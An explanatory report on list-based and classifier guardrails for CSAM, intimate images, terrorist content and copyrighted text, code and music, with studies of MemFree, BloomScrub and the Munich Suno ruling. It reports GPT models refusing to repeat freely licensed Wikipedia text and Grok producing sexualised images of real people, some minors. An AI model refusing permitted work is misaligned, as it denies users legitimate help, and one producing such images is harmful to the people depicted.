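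Developers can also add checks outside the model. OpenAI suggests that they block or refuse requests containing CSAM-related keywords or web addresses, and warn users who make such requests. Blocking listed terms is a registry-based guardrail applied to text. Developers can also run requests through OpenAI's Moderation API, which is a classifier. However, its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, and OpenAI cautions that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. A developer who relied on it alone would leave the generated images unchecked. NCMEC's policy paper recommends hashing, image classifiers or both for generative AI services too.

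These safeguards protect services whose developers keep control of the model. Someone who runs an altered copy of an open model on their own computer can leave them out, so the UK has passed a law about the altered models themselves. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in July 2026. According to the government's factsheet, it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

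### The UK's defence for testing

To test whether an image generator will refuse to produce CSAM, a developer has to ask it for CSAM, and if the safeguard fails, the test may produce some. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether a model can generate such material (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

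The government responded with a testing defence in the same Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Since 29 June 2026, the Act has allowed the Secretary of State to create defences by regulation for authorised people. A company is protected only once regulations cover its tests and it has its own authorisation from the Secretary of State, which may come with conditions and fees.

The power also covers only tests of whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. An authorised tester could learn how often a generator's safeguards fail, but a researcher who wanted to measure the recall of an upload classifier would not clearly qualify.

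Testing also remains voluntary. The IWF welcomed the UK's plans but noted that no law requires companies to test their models before release or to share the results. In March 2026, the IWF's chief executive, Smith, was still calling on the EU to implement its AI Act in a way that would let companies test models together with designated authorities (IWF, *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026).

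### From a score to a report

Critics object that a classifier's score is weak grounds for reporting someone to the police. Analysts have reviewed every image on NCMEC's list, but a classifier can give a high score to a new picture that no person has assessed. The score measures how closely the picture resembles the training examples, and a parent's photograph of a child in the bath could share some of their features.

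Developers reply that the classifier does not make the decision. Thorn describes its flags as candidates for further review, and Ars Technica reported that a human reviewer would remain involved in the version sold with Hive. On this view, the score only determines which files a person looks at first, and the report is based on that person's judgment.

This is a good answer if the review happens before the report. Amazon's scan of training data showed what can go wrong without review, even when files are matched against a list. Review also takes time. The 12 specialists in The Decoder's story spent 87.5 hours on 11,108 images, or about 28 seconds each. At that pace, reviewing the 3.84 million files that Thorn's classifier flagged in 2025 would take about 30,000 hours. A service that falls behind will be tempted to review less carefully or to report files based on the classifier's score alone.

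Human review still intrudes on privacy, because staff open every lawful picture that the classifier wrongly flags, and some of those may be private pictures of somebody's children. Reviewers can also be wrong, particularly about the age of an older teenager. Stroebel told Gioino that, besides recognising CSAM, investigators must work out whether a new image shows a child in danger now or came from an AI generator.

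The new UK rules limit the intrusion on privacy by covering only content that users share publicly. Martin reported that large platforms will have to look for previously unseen CSAM from February 2027, if Parliament approves. The minister, Murray (2026), used softer wording in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, describing the measure as a recommendation in a code of practice, which sets out steps that companies can take to meet their legal duties. Being wrongly flagged could have serious consequences for a user, because the rules also call for permanent bans on adults who share CSAM, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report an image they did not want.

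A separate power covers private messages. It lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited detection software, which must meet the government's accuracy standards. The standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them.

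## Lists for intimate images and terrorist content, where context matters

A list works well for known CSAM because posting a copy is never acceptable, whatever the purpose. Other material may break a platform's rules in one post and comply with them in another.

Let m be the share of flagged files that really are copies of listed items, and v the share of those copies that break the rules where they appear. Then:

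precision = m × v

For known CSAM, v is practically 1, so precision depends only on how well the matching works. If v is 0.8, even perfect matching leaves one flag in five wrong. A better hash or a stricter threshold can raise m, but v depends on who posted the file and why. Copyrighted clips raise the same difficulty because the law permits some uses of them, and so do intimate images and terrorist content.

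### Intimate images and consent

The same photograph of a naked adult can be lawful on one website and unlawful on another. A performer may sell it to subscribers, and a former partner may post the identical file out of revenge. A classifier that recognises nudity would detect both copies, but it could not determine whether the person pictured had consented to each posting, because the image is the same in both cases.

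StopNCII (short for non-consensual intimate images) is a free service that lets the person in a picture decide whether to submit it. The British charity SWGfL launched it in December 2021. An adult who fears that somebody will share an intimate image of them selects it on their phone or computer. The device computes the hash and sends only that to StopNCII, which passes it to participating companies such as Facebook, TikTok and Reddit. Each company looks for matches on its own service and decides whether they break its rules. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. It is separate from the American law of the same name.

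Many victims would not send the picture to a stranger, so keeping it on the device is essential. But this means StopNCII cannot check what the picture shows or who is in it. Unlike an entry on NCMEC's list, a StopNCII entry relies on the word of whoever submitted it, so a company that removed every match without looking could take down harmless pictures.

The list works despite the problem of consent because the person depicted has usually objected to every copy. For that picture, v is close to 1, though it would be much lower for nude pictures in general. The list works less well for performers, who may want a picture to stay on a subscription site but be removed everywhere else.

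The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, also relies on the person depicted. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must state the person's good-faith belief that the image was published without their consent. The Act covers real images and realistic fakes, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

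Platforms must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Act does not prescribe a technique. A platform could argue that a compressed copy is no longer identical and use only cryptographic hashes, but perceptual hashes would protect victims better.

The Act also shields platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A platform that cannot tell whether someone consented therefore has good reason to remove the picture. This favours victims but makes a false request more likely to succeed.

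### Why a new fake has no entry

Both StopNCII and the Act can deal with AI-generated fakes, but only once the person depicted knows that a fake exists. Another fake of the same person would need its own entry.

The limits of lists were obvious in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised versions of photographs of real people. Most of the targets were women, and some were minors. The originals were often ordinary photographs that would not be on any list, and the resulting images were new. To prevent the images from being made, Grok or a classifier attached to it had to judge the request or the result.

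Regulators in several countries opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not limit what they could request. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. A rule like this also blocks people who want to edit pictures of themselves, because the generator cannot verify consent. That inconvenience is small compared with the harm to the people targeted.

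### The shared database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Now an independent nonprofit, it runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content. A member company that finds such content on its own service can add the hash, with labels describing the content, so that other members can look for copies. GIFCT can also add hashes itself, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Only GIFCT and members that have completed an information-sharing agreement can access the database.

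GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. TikTok and Anthropic joined that year, and X, formerly Twitter, left. Not every member uses the database. The report lists 23 companies and services that had connected or were connecting to it.

Originally, the database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State (ISIS). GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out three ways for content to qualify:

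- A terrorist entity on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list produced it.
- The perpetrator of an attack, or an accomplice, created it, and the attack led GIFCT to activate certain levels of its emergency procedure.
- It meets a set of behavioural criteria. The producer must be non-governmental and have a core ideology of hatred towards a protected group. The content must carry a recognisable mark of affiliation, such as a logo or slogan, and must advocate violence.

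The behavioural route also requires the content to fall into a listed category, such as attackers' manifestos or branded terrorist publications. GIFCT added this route partly to correct the bias from relying on the UN list, which had left out most white supremacist material. Many people interviewed for the *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), which GIFCT commissioned from the business and human rights consultancy BSR, worried about the effect of this bias on Muslim users.

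The database grew slightly in 2025, as a comparison with the previous year's report, GIFCT (2025), shows. All the figures are approximate.

| Contents of the database | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Visually distinct images | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Visually distinct videos | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 |

The database has about six hashes for every distinct item, so the headline figure of 2.4 million greatly overstates how much different material it covers. This is partly because the database accepts several kinds of hash, and probably also because people keep posting altered versions of the same file. The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman livestreamed, accounts for 90,772 hashes. In 2025 the database gained about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items stayed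 at about 408,000. Most of the new hashes may have been versions of items already listed, or members may have removed about as many items as they added.

Even 2.4 million is small beside NCMEC's 12.1 million. Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps its own list of 213,512 hashes, gives several reasons for the gap in *Understanding hash list sizes*. Terrorist groups release material irregularly and through channels they control, and work against CSAM has had decades of legal backing and investment. Context also often determines whether terrorist content breaks a law or a platform's rules, so verifying each entry takes more care.

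### News reports and evidence of atrocities

GIFCT's criteria cover who made the content and what it contains, but not who posts it later. A match would therefore be technically correct even if a newspaper had used a picture from an ISIS magazine to illustrate a report, or a lawyer had uploaded an execution video as evidence of a war crime.

The labels give some idea of how much of the database this could affect. About 92% of hashes are labelled by type of behaviour. Of these, about 76% are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts and 16% as graphic violence connected with an attack. Investigators and journalists may have legitimate reasons to show either kind of material.

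The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that sharing a list multiplies the damage from a mistake. If YouTube wrongly classified a video of an atrocity as terrorist content and added its hash to the list, the video could disappear from many platforms at once. EFF cites an estimate by the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence from the Syrian war, that platforms were taking down about 13% of videos documenting human rights violations in Syria. The figure rose to 20% during the coronavirus pandemic, when companies relied more on automated moderation.

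In 2020, Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* found that 619 (11%) of the 5,396 posts and videos the organisation had cited as evidence in its reports since 2007 were no longer online. Platforms remove material for many reasons, and often with their own classifiers, so neither this figure nor the Syrian figures show that GIFCT's database was responsible.

GIFCT replies that adding a hash triggers no automatic action on another member's service, and that each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match. GIFCT's diagram of the process shows a person reviewing the match before the company acts. If every company worked this way, matches would only be candidates for removal, and a reviewer could see when one came from a newspaper.

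It is harder to establish whether companies actually do this. Human Rights Watch expected small companies to remove matches automatically because they could not afford to review them. People who knew how small companies worked told BSR the opposite, that many lacked the technology for automated moderation and had to review content by hand. The concern remained in October 2025. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among companies and human rights experts, notes that smaller platforms have less capacity to review matches. GIFCT's account of the database in its latest report has no figures on how many matches members found, how many they removed, or how many users successfully appealed. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate v.

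Members can also tell GIFCT whether they agree with an entry. By the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had such feedback, nearly all of it positive. That is encouraging for the entries members looked at, but they were not a random sample. Rechecking old entries can be impossible because companies delete the original files when their retention periods end. GIFCT lists this as one reason members may remove a hash.

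BSR recommended that companies have a person, and ideally two, approve every hash before adding it, and that any company using the database for moderation have an adequate appeals process. GIFCT has since adopted a human rights policy, which it updated in May 2026. Researchers at START, a terrorism research consortium, reviewed the inclusion criteria, and according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT planned to carry out their recommendations during 2025.

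Better review would not solve every problem, because even a correct removal can destroy evidence. A platform may rightly remove an execution video posted by a terrorist group that a prosecutor needs years later. BSR notes that US law allows companies to keep most removed content for only 90 days unless the authorities ask them to preserve it. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive for such material, modelled partly on NCMEC, which is allowed to keep the CSAM that companies report. An archive is better than leaving propaganda online for the sake of future trials.

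One participant in the Global Network Initiative discussion thought that not using shared lists probably carried greater human rights risks than using them, particularly for protecting children and preventing violence. The Christchurch figures support this to some extent. When people keep reposting a recording of a massacre, few of the copies are likely to be journalism, so v may be quite high in the first hours after an attack. It may fall later, as reporters and courts begin to examine the recording.

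Some platforms deal with context by keeping a second list, of accounts that they either exempt from automatic removal or review more carefully. TSPA calls this allowlisting and mentions news outlets and public figures as typical entries. It helps an established newspaper, but not a witness who opens an account to post a single video. It can also protect people who post abusive material. In 2019 a professional footballer in Brazil posted a video on Instagram that included semi-nude pictures of someone else without their consent. Instagram took about a day to remove it, and the incident was later linked to the extra layer of review that its parent company gave to prominent users.

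### When a classifier lacks context too

A classifier can consider context only if it has access to it. The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes* describes a BBC test that used dummy accounts to upload four videos by Ihor Zakharenko, a journalist who had filmed the aftermath of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Instagram removed three of them within a minute, and YouTube removed the same three within ten minutes. Nothing on the dummy accounts indicated that the footage came from a journalist, so the platforms had little to judge except the violence.

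Kashmir Hill reported the best-known case of this kind in the New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021, a nurse asked for photographs of a San Francisco toddler's infection before a video consultation, and the father's phone automatically copied them to his Google account. Google's classifier flagged them as possible CSAM, and Google closed the account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hill also found a father in Houston with a similar story.

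No list would have flagged these photographs, because they were new. The classifier could analyse them but had no information about the nurse's request, which was what made them innocent. Human review did not help either. Google said its reviewers, trained by paediatricians to recognise medical conditions, had not noticed a rash or redness. They apparently had no more information than the classifier about why the father had taken the photographs.

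These events are more than five years old, and two cases are too few to show how often such mistakes happened then, let alone how often current classifiers make them. In October 2022 Google announced that it would give suspended users more detail about the reason and let them submit more context when they appealed, including documents from the police or independent professionals. A parent in the same position could now send a doctor's letter with the appeal, but the account would already be suspended.

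## Matching text, code and music against protected works

Copyright also depends on context, and with AI the copy may come from the model rather than from a user. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, describe two ways this happens. A model may repeat a passage it memorised during training, or a document it found through a search while answering. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers it well established that deployed frontier models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text, and researchers have recovered long passages of books from them.

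In the United States, developers usually defend training on copyrighted material as fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. That defence is weaker when a model's output closely resembles the original. Developers therefore have good reason to compare outputs with a list of protected works, even if they believe their training was lawful.

### Cutting text into overlapping runs

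Matching systems cut each protected work into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and list every run. They cut the model's output in the same way and look up each run in the list. This can detect a model repeating one page of a book. A single fingerprint of the whole book would miss that, because the page alone has a different fingerprint.

Suppose n is five and the protected work is this sentence of 12 words:

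- The old lighthouse keeper counted eleven ships before the fog came in.

The first run is "the old lighthouse keeper counted", the second is "old lighthouse keeper counted eleven", and so on. A text of W words contains W - n + 1 runs of n words, so this one contains eight. If a model writes the same sentence with "twelve" instead of "eleven", the five runs that include the changed word no longer match, but the other three still match, so the system detects the copy.

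Small changes break up long matching runs more easily than short ones, but short runs are more likely to match by coincidence. Cooper explains that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments), or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation. A 2026 study counted matches as short as five words and concluded that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper rejects this figure, partly because the researchers pooled matches from about 100 times as much generated text as each book contained. Ordinary phrases will match somewhere in that much text.

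A guardrail can reasonably look for shorter runs of matching text than a researcher would, because it only has to find copied text, not prove where the model learned it. But it should not treat one short match as a violation.

### Storing the runs in a Bloom filter

A large collection of books and articles contains billions of runs, and a system has to check every run in every answer against that list. Many systems store the list in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an entry but sometimes reports a match for something not on the list.

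A Bloom filter represents a list of runs of text as a row of m bits, all initially 0. Each of k hash functions converts a run into a position in the row. To add a run, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a run, it checks the bits at the run's k positions. If any bit is 0, the run cannot be on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all are 1, the run is probably on the list, but other entries may have set the same bits.

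In the usual formula for the false positive rate, n is the number of entries in the filter, not the number of words in a run. After the program has added n entries, it has set a bit kn times, so the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(-kn/m), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance that it is 1 is therefore 1 - e^(-kn/m). A false match needs all k bits to be 1:

false positive rate = (1 - e^(-kn/m))^k

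With 10 bits per entry and seven hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and the false-positive rate is (1 - 0.497)^7, or about 0.8%. A billion runs would take up about 1.25 gigabytes, however long each run is. Doubling both the bits per entry and the number of hash functions would reduce the rate to about 0.007%.

A 300-word answer contains 291 runs of ten words, so at a false-match rate of 0.8% per lookup, even an entirely original answer would produce more than two false matches on average. A system that blocked any answer with a match would block most answers. To avoid this, it needs a larger filter or a rule that requires several matches in a row.

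A standard Bloom filter also has no safe way to delete an entry, because other entries may share its bits. If a publisher licenses its archive to an AI company, the company has to rebuild the filter without those works or keep a separate filter for each publisher.

### Choosing another word or rewriting the passage

MemFree, a method developed by Ippolito and colleagues, checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a listed run, MemFree tries the model's next most likely token, and continues until it finds one that does not.

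MemFree stops the model from producing any listed run of text exactly, but it changes the output as little as possible. The model often produces the same passage slightly altered or with a damaged word. In one example, "forecasted" became "forecast" and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. MemFree also needs the model's probabilities for each token, so a company that uses somebody else's model through a restricted interface may be unable to apply it.

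BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, introduced, waits until the model has finished. It works as follows:

1. A Bloom filter checks every run of 25 characters in the answer, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters.
2. The program joins consecutive matches into longer quotations. For example, 26 matches in a row make a quotation of 50 characters.
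3. If any quotation reaches the length limit, a second language model receives the list of quotations and rewrites the answer to remove them.
4. The program checks the new version and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If a long quotation remains, the system can decline to answer.

Joining the matches largely solves the problem of false ones, because even at a false-match rate of 0.8%, the chance of 26 in a row is practically zero. Since a Bloom filter never misses an entry, the last step guarantees that no answer contains a quotation longer than the limit from any listed work. Zhang and colleagues call this "certified" takedown, though the certificate covers only exact quotation.

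### GitHub Copilot's filter

In June 2022, GitHub added one of the best-known commercial text-matching guardrails to Copilot, its AI tool for writing computer code. Developers could block any suggestion of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring differences in spacing, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

Copilot now checks each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Developers or their employers can block or allow matches. If they allow them, Copilot links to the matching code and names any licence it finds. According to GitHub, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can miss recent code.

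Some versions of GitHub Copilot cannot block matching code. GitHub announced in February 2026, in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, that its coding agent, which works through programming tasks in the background, does not support blocking. Even if a company's policy is to block matches, the agent writes the matching code and highlights it in a log. GitHub's *Supported surfaces for policies* lists two of Copilot's seven versions as able only to annotate matches. For these versions, the protection depends on someone reading the log before the company uses the code.

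Copilot's index is an unusual registry because most of the code in it is not forbidden. Many public repositories have licences that let anyone reuse the code on certain conditions. Some matches are also weak evidence of copying. To test the feature, GitHub suggests asking for "fizz buzz", a beginner's exercise that thousands of programmers have solved in much the same way. In a sample log, one solution matches two repositories, one whose licence sets conditions on reuse and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. The match is correct, but it doesn't show that Copilot copied either repository, or that either programmer could claim such a common solution.

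Showing the match and its licence therefore suits code better than blocking alone, provided that someone reads them. Businesses may still prefer to block, since GitHub originally promised to cover legal claims against customers who used the filter, though it has since extended that promise to customers who display matches.

### Testing the methods

Wei and colleagues built a test called CoTaEval to compare ways of stopping a model from repeating listed works. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from a CNN news article or book chapter and compared its continuation with the original, using eight measures of exact copying, near copying and similarity of meaning. Because copyright does not protect facts, they also tested whether the model could still answer questions about the articles and summarise the chapters.

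To combine the eight measures, the researchers calculated a win rate for each method. They compared its output with that of another randomly chosen method, using a random passage and a random measure. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the method's output was less similar to the original. It ranks the methods but does not give the share of copying that each one prevents.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on news articles so that it would memorise them. The table shows the results for five of the setups. The score for facts, out of 100, measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. MT-Bench, scored out of 10, tests general conversation.

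| Method | Win rate | Facts from listed articles | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00× |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00× |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94× |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 0.53× |
| Unlearning (most successful of four versions) | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00× |

A system prompt is a standing instruction to the model, in this case not to reproduce copyrighted material. It uses no list and relies on the model to comply. Unlearning retrains the model to forget the listed works. It had the highest win rate here, but it removed many facts and badly damaged the model's general ability. Two of the other versions had win rates above 60% but reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.5.

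R-CAD looks up the listed passage closest to the user's request and lowers the probability of the words that passage would suggest. This roughly halved the model's speed. The score for facts in the table comes from questions that did not trigger R-CAD. When R-CAD retrieved the relevant article every time, the score fell to 5.7.

MemFree hardly improved on no protection in this experiment, but it did much better when the researchers gave a model the listed text as if it had come from a search. On news articles, its win rate with the 7B model was 45.7%, against 59.1% for the system prompt. With Llama 2 70B, MemFree reached 62.8% and the system prompt 28.4%. The better choice for news therefore depended on the model, although Wei and colleagues describe the two models as behaving similarly. On books, MemFree had the higher win rate with both models.

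MemFree made both models' answers about the listed news articles less accurate. The smaller model's score fell from 53.9 to 47.3, and the larger model's from 59.5 to 51.4. Some facts, such as names and titles, are hard to state without repeating a few words of the article. No method did well on everything. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Zhang and colleagues built on CoTaEval a year later, but examined the worst answers as well as the average. A company can be sued over one long quotation even if its model rarely copies anything. The team trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 28,000 New York Times articles and, in a separate test, on 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

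| Method | Longest match, New York Times (characters) | Longest match, CNN and Daily Mail (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

The system prompt had a somewhat better win rate than no protection in both tests, but it did not shorten the longest match, and a list was clearly better at that. An instruction may make a model copy less often without making the worst case less serious.

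Without protection, roughly a fifth of answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.1% or less, with almost no loss of accuracy on factual questions. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers in the New York Times test and 5.6% in the other. Declining to answer in these cases reduced both figures to zero but made some answers less useful. Many of the remaining quotations contained long names that copyright does not protect, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" (62 characters).

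### Recognising recordings

Music services match recordings with audio fingerprints. A typical system divides a recording into very short slices, measures how strong the sound is at each pitch in each one, and turns the most prominent features into a series of codes. It then looks for a listed recording with the same codes in the same order. Compression and background noise change some of the codes, but usually leave enough to identify the recording, even from a short clip.

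Suno and Udio, two companies whose AI models generate songs, let users upload audio as a starting point, so someone could upload a hit record and ask for a variation on it. Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity* announced that the company had built identification technology from Audible Magic, a music-matching company, into its upload process. The partnership dates from October 2024, and Audible Magic says the technology is meant to block copyrighted recordings. Udio followed in April 2025 with an agreement that, according to Audible Magic, covers infringement checks and fingerprinting of Udio's own tracks.

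Context matters less for uploads to AI generators than for music in ordinary videos. Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works* explains that rights holders generally welcome fans' use of licensed music on social media, but take a "default block" position on these uploads. A match is therefore usually enough reason to reject the file. An exception would be a musician who uploads their own released song, because the fingerprint identifies the recording and not the uploader.

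Audio fingerprints are much less useful for identifying new performances of a song. If another singer performs it in a different key, at a different speed and with other instruments, the pattern of sound changes almost completely. A listener still recognises the tune because the intervals between the notes are the same, but an ordinary fingerprint describes the sound of one recording. The law protects both the recording, which a record company may own, and the composition, which the songwriter or a publisher owns. A check that finds only copies of recordings therefore gives the songwriter little protection.

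Cover detection tries to close this gap by comparing features that survive a new performance, such as melody. Audible Magic sells it as a separate product, Version ID. Cover detection has to tolerate greater differences than recording matching does, and many songs share short melodies and chord sequences, so it is more likely to match unrelated songs. Even a low rate of false matches would be a serious problem when checking a music generator's output. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, estimates that Suno's users create about 7 million songs a day. If a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would block about 7,000 original songs daily.

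### The Munich ruling on Suno

An upload check also cannot work if the user uploads no audio. GEMA tested Suno by typing in the original lyrics of six songs, their titles and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for Alphaville's "Forever Young". The prompts did not describe the melody, harmony or rhythm, yet Suno produced recordings that closely resembled the originals. GEMA sued over the music and not the lyrics, which its own staff and lawyers had supplied.

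On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), ordered Suno to stop copying the six works to train models in the United States, storing the works in models in Germany, offering those models there, and distributing the songs that resembled the works. The sixth work was only the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Each further violation could cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose revenue and pay damages for some of the works, but the court has not yet set the amount. The judgment was not final when issued, and DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reported that Suno disagreed with it and was considering an appeal.

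Suno had told the court that its guardrails included a filter that "reliably" stopped users from entering protected lyrics word for word, limits on artists' names and audio uploads, and a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA replied that these measures had not been in place when it sued. A working lyrics filter would have stopped GEMA's prompts, but it would have protected a melody only indirectly, because it checks the words a user enters and not the music that comes out.

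The court also treated the model as an infringing copy. It inferred from the outputs that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno had memorised the works, and held that storing a work in a model's parameters counts as reproduction. On this view, even a perfect check on outputs would not make the model lawful, because it would still contain the protected work. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* contrasts the ruling with a November 2025 decision by the High Court of England and Wales, which found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images.

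GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, and only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno argued that GEMA had deliberately steered the model towards the originals over months of testing. GEMA said that other outputs had also infringed its members' rights and that it had chosen the clearest example for each song. More than one of the 176 attempts may therefore have produced a copy. The court thought that even a rate of one in 176 could affect the market, since Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024.

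Suno has since changed its training data. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported in September that version 6 was trained on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users, and that Suno would retire its earlier models. Licensing reduces the number of works a guardrail has to block, but a guardrail is still needed because users may have uploaded music that belongs to somebody else.

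### Works on no list and passages in new words

No organisation could compile a complete list of copyrighted works, because in most countries copyright begins when somebody creates an original work, without any registration. A teenager's poem on a small website may have the same legal protection as a bestselling novel, but nobody is likely to send it to an AI company for its filter. Registries mostly protect well-represented authors, because they can include what publishers supply, what a society such as GEMA has in its database, or what a company can collect itself, as GitHub does with public code.

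Licensed data can also contain protected text that the company doesn't know about. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that pays for posts from Reddit, an online forum. Some users may have copied those posts from books or newspapers, and the company has almost no chance of tracing the origin of every one. It may discover a protected passage only after training, when the owner complains. Adding the passage to a filter is much quicker than retraining the model, which is an advantage of lists even though they will never be complete.

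The other coverage gap is paraphrase. A model could rewrite the sentence about the lighthouse as "Eleven vessels had passed by the time mist hid the sea from the man who tended the light." This means much the same as the original but shares no run of five words with it, so a text-matching filter would find no match.

A filter that looks for matching runs of words misses paraphrases, which is often the right result. Anyone may report the facts in a news article in their own words, and a filter that prevented this would block lawful answers. But a version of a novel that follows every scene closely may infringe copyright even if its sentences are new. Matching shorter runs would not help a filter distinguish the two cases, since it would mostly add coincidental matches.

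This gap is especially important for BloomScrub, because it removes long quotations by paraphrasing them. In the test on CNN and Daily Mail articles, it cut the longest match by 84%, from 314 characters to 50. The worst result on a measure that adds up all shared sequences of words fell by only 28%, from 117 words to 84. The rewriting had broken up the long quotations, but at least one answer still shared a lot of wording with the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing exact quotations is necessary but not sufficient, and that no existing method can guarantee the same protection against paraphrase.

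## Leaving copyright decisions to the model

In principle, a model that relies on its own judgment can decline to copy a poem that isn't on any list, and can discuss a novel without retelling it scene by scene. To do this well, it has to answer several legal questions correctly.

### Is the work still protected?

Copyright expires at different times in different countries. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, copyright on a poem generally lasts for 70 years after the year the poet died. In the United States, copyright has expired on every poem published before 1931.

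The British poet Siegfried Sassoon published "Everyone Sang" in 1919 and died in 1967. The poem is therefore in the public domain in the United States but under copyright in Britain until the end of 2037. A user in Chicago and another in London might both ask a chatbot for the full text.

A text match would identify the poem in both cases, but it would not show whether the chatbot may reproduce it. A registry could store the poem's copyright expiry date for every country, but somebody would have to research those dates, and the check would need the user's location.

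The model's training data isn't enough to determine whether the poem is under copyright either. It may include American websites that offer the poem freely and British books that print it with a copyright notice. It also goes out of date, because more works enter the public domain every January. Even if the training data gave both countries' rules correctly, the model could not choose between them without the user's location.

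### Is the output too similar, and does the user have permission?

If the output is not an exact copy of the original, the model must judge how similar the two are. A plaintiff in a copyright infringement case usually has to prove "substantial similarity", which *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as very difficult to determine in practice. There is no fixed number of shared words at which a summary becomes an unlawful copy.

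The EU's Court of Justice is considering this problem in its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot retrieved its news articles and reused them in answers. The case concerns a right of press publishers that is related to copyright. On 3 November 2026 an Advocate General published a non-binding opinion. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in his view, an answer can infringe this right if it lets readers skip the article, but the facts remain free to use. Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026) mentions answers that reproduce "recognizable portions" of an article. A model would have to apply such a test to every answer about the news.

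Copying may also be lawful if the owner has licensed it or an exception applies, such as fair use in the United States or quotation for criticism in Europe. The model often lacks the facts needed to settle either question. The user in London might be reviewing Sassoon's work or have permission from the poet's estate, but the chatbot has only the user's word for it.

Models have been overly cautious about copyright even when the licence was easy to establish. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT models sometimes refused to repeat Wikipedia text, citing copyright. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text under certain conditions.

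### How early chatbots treated old and new books

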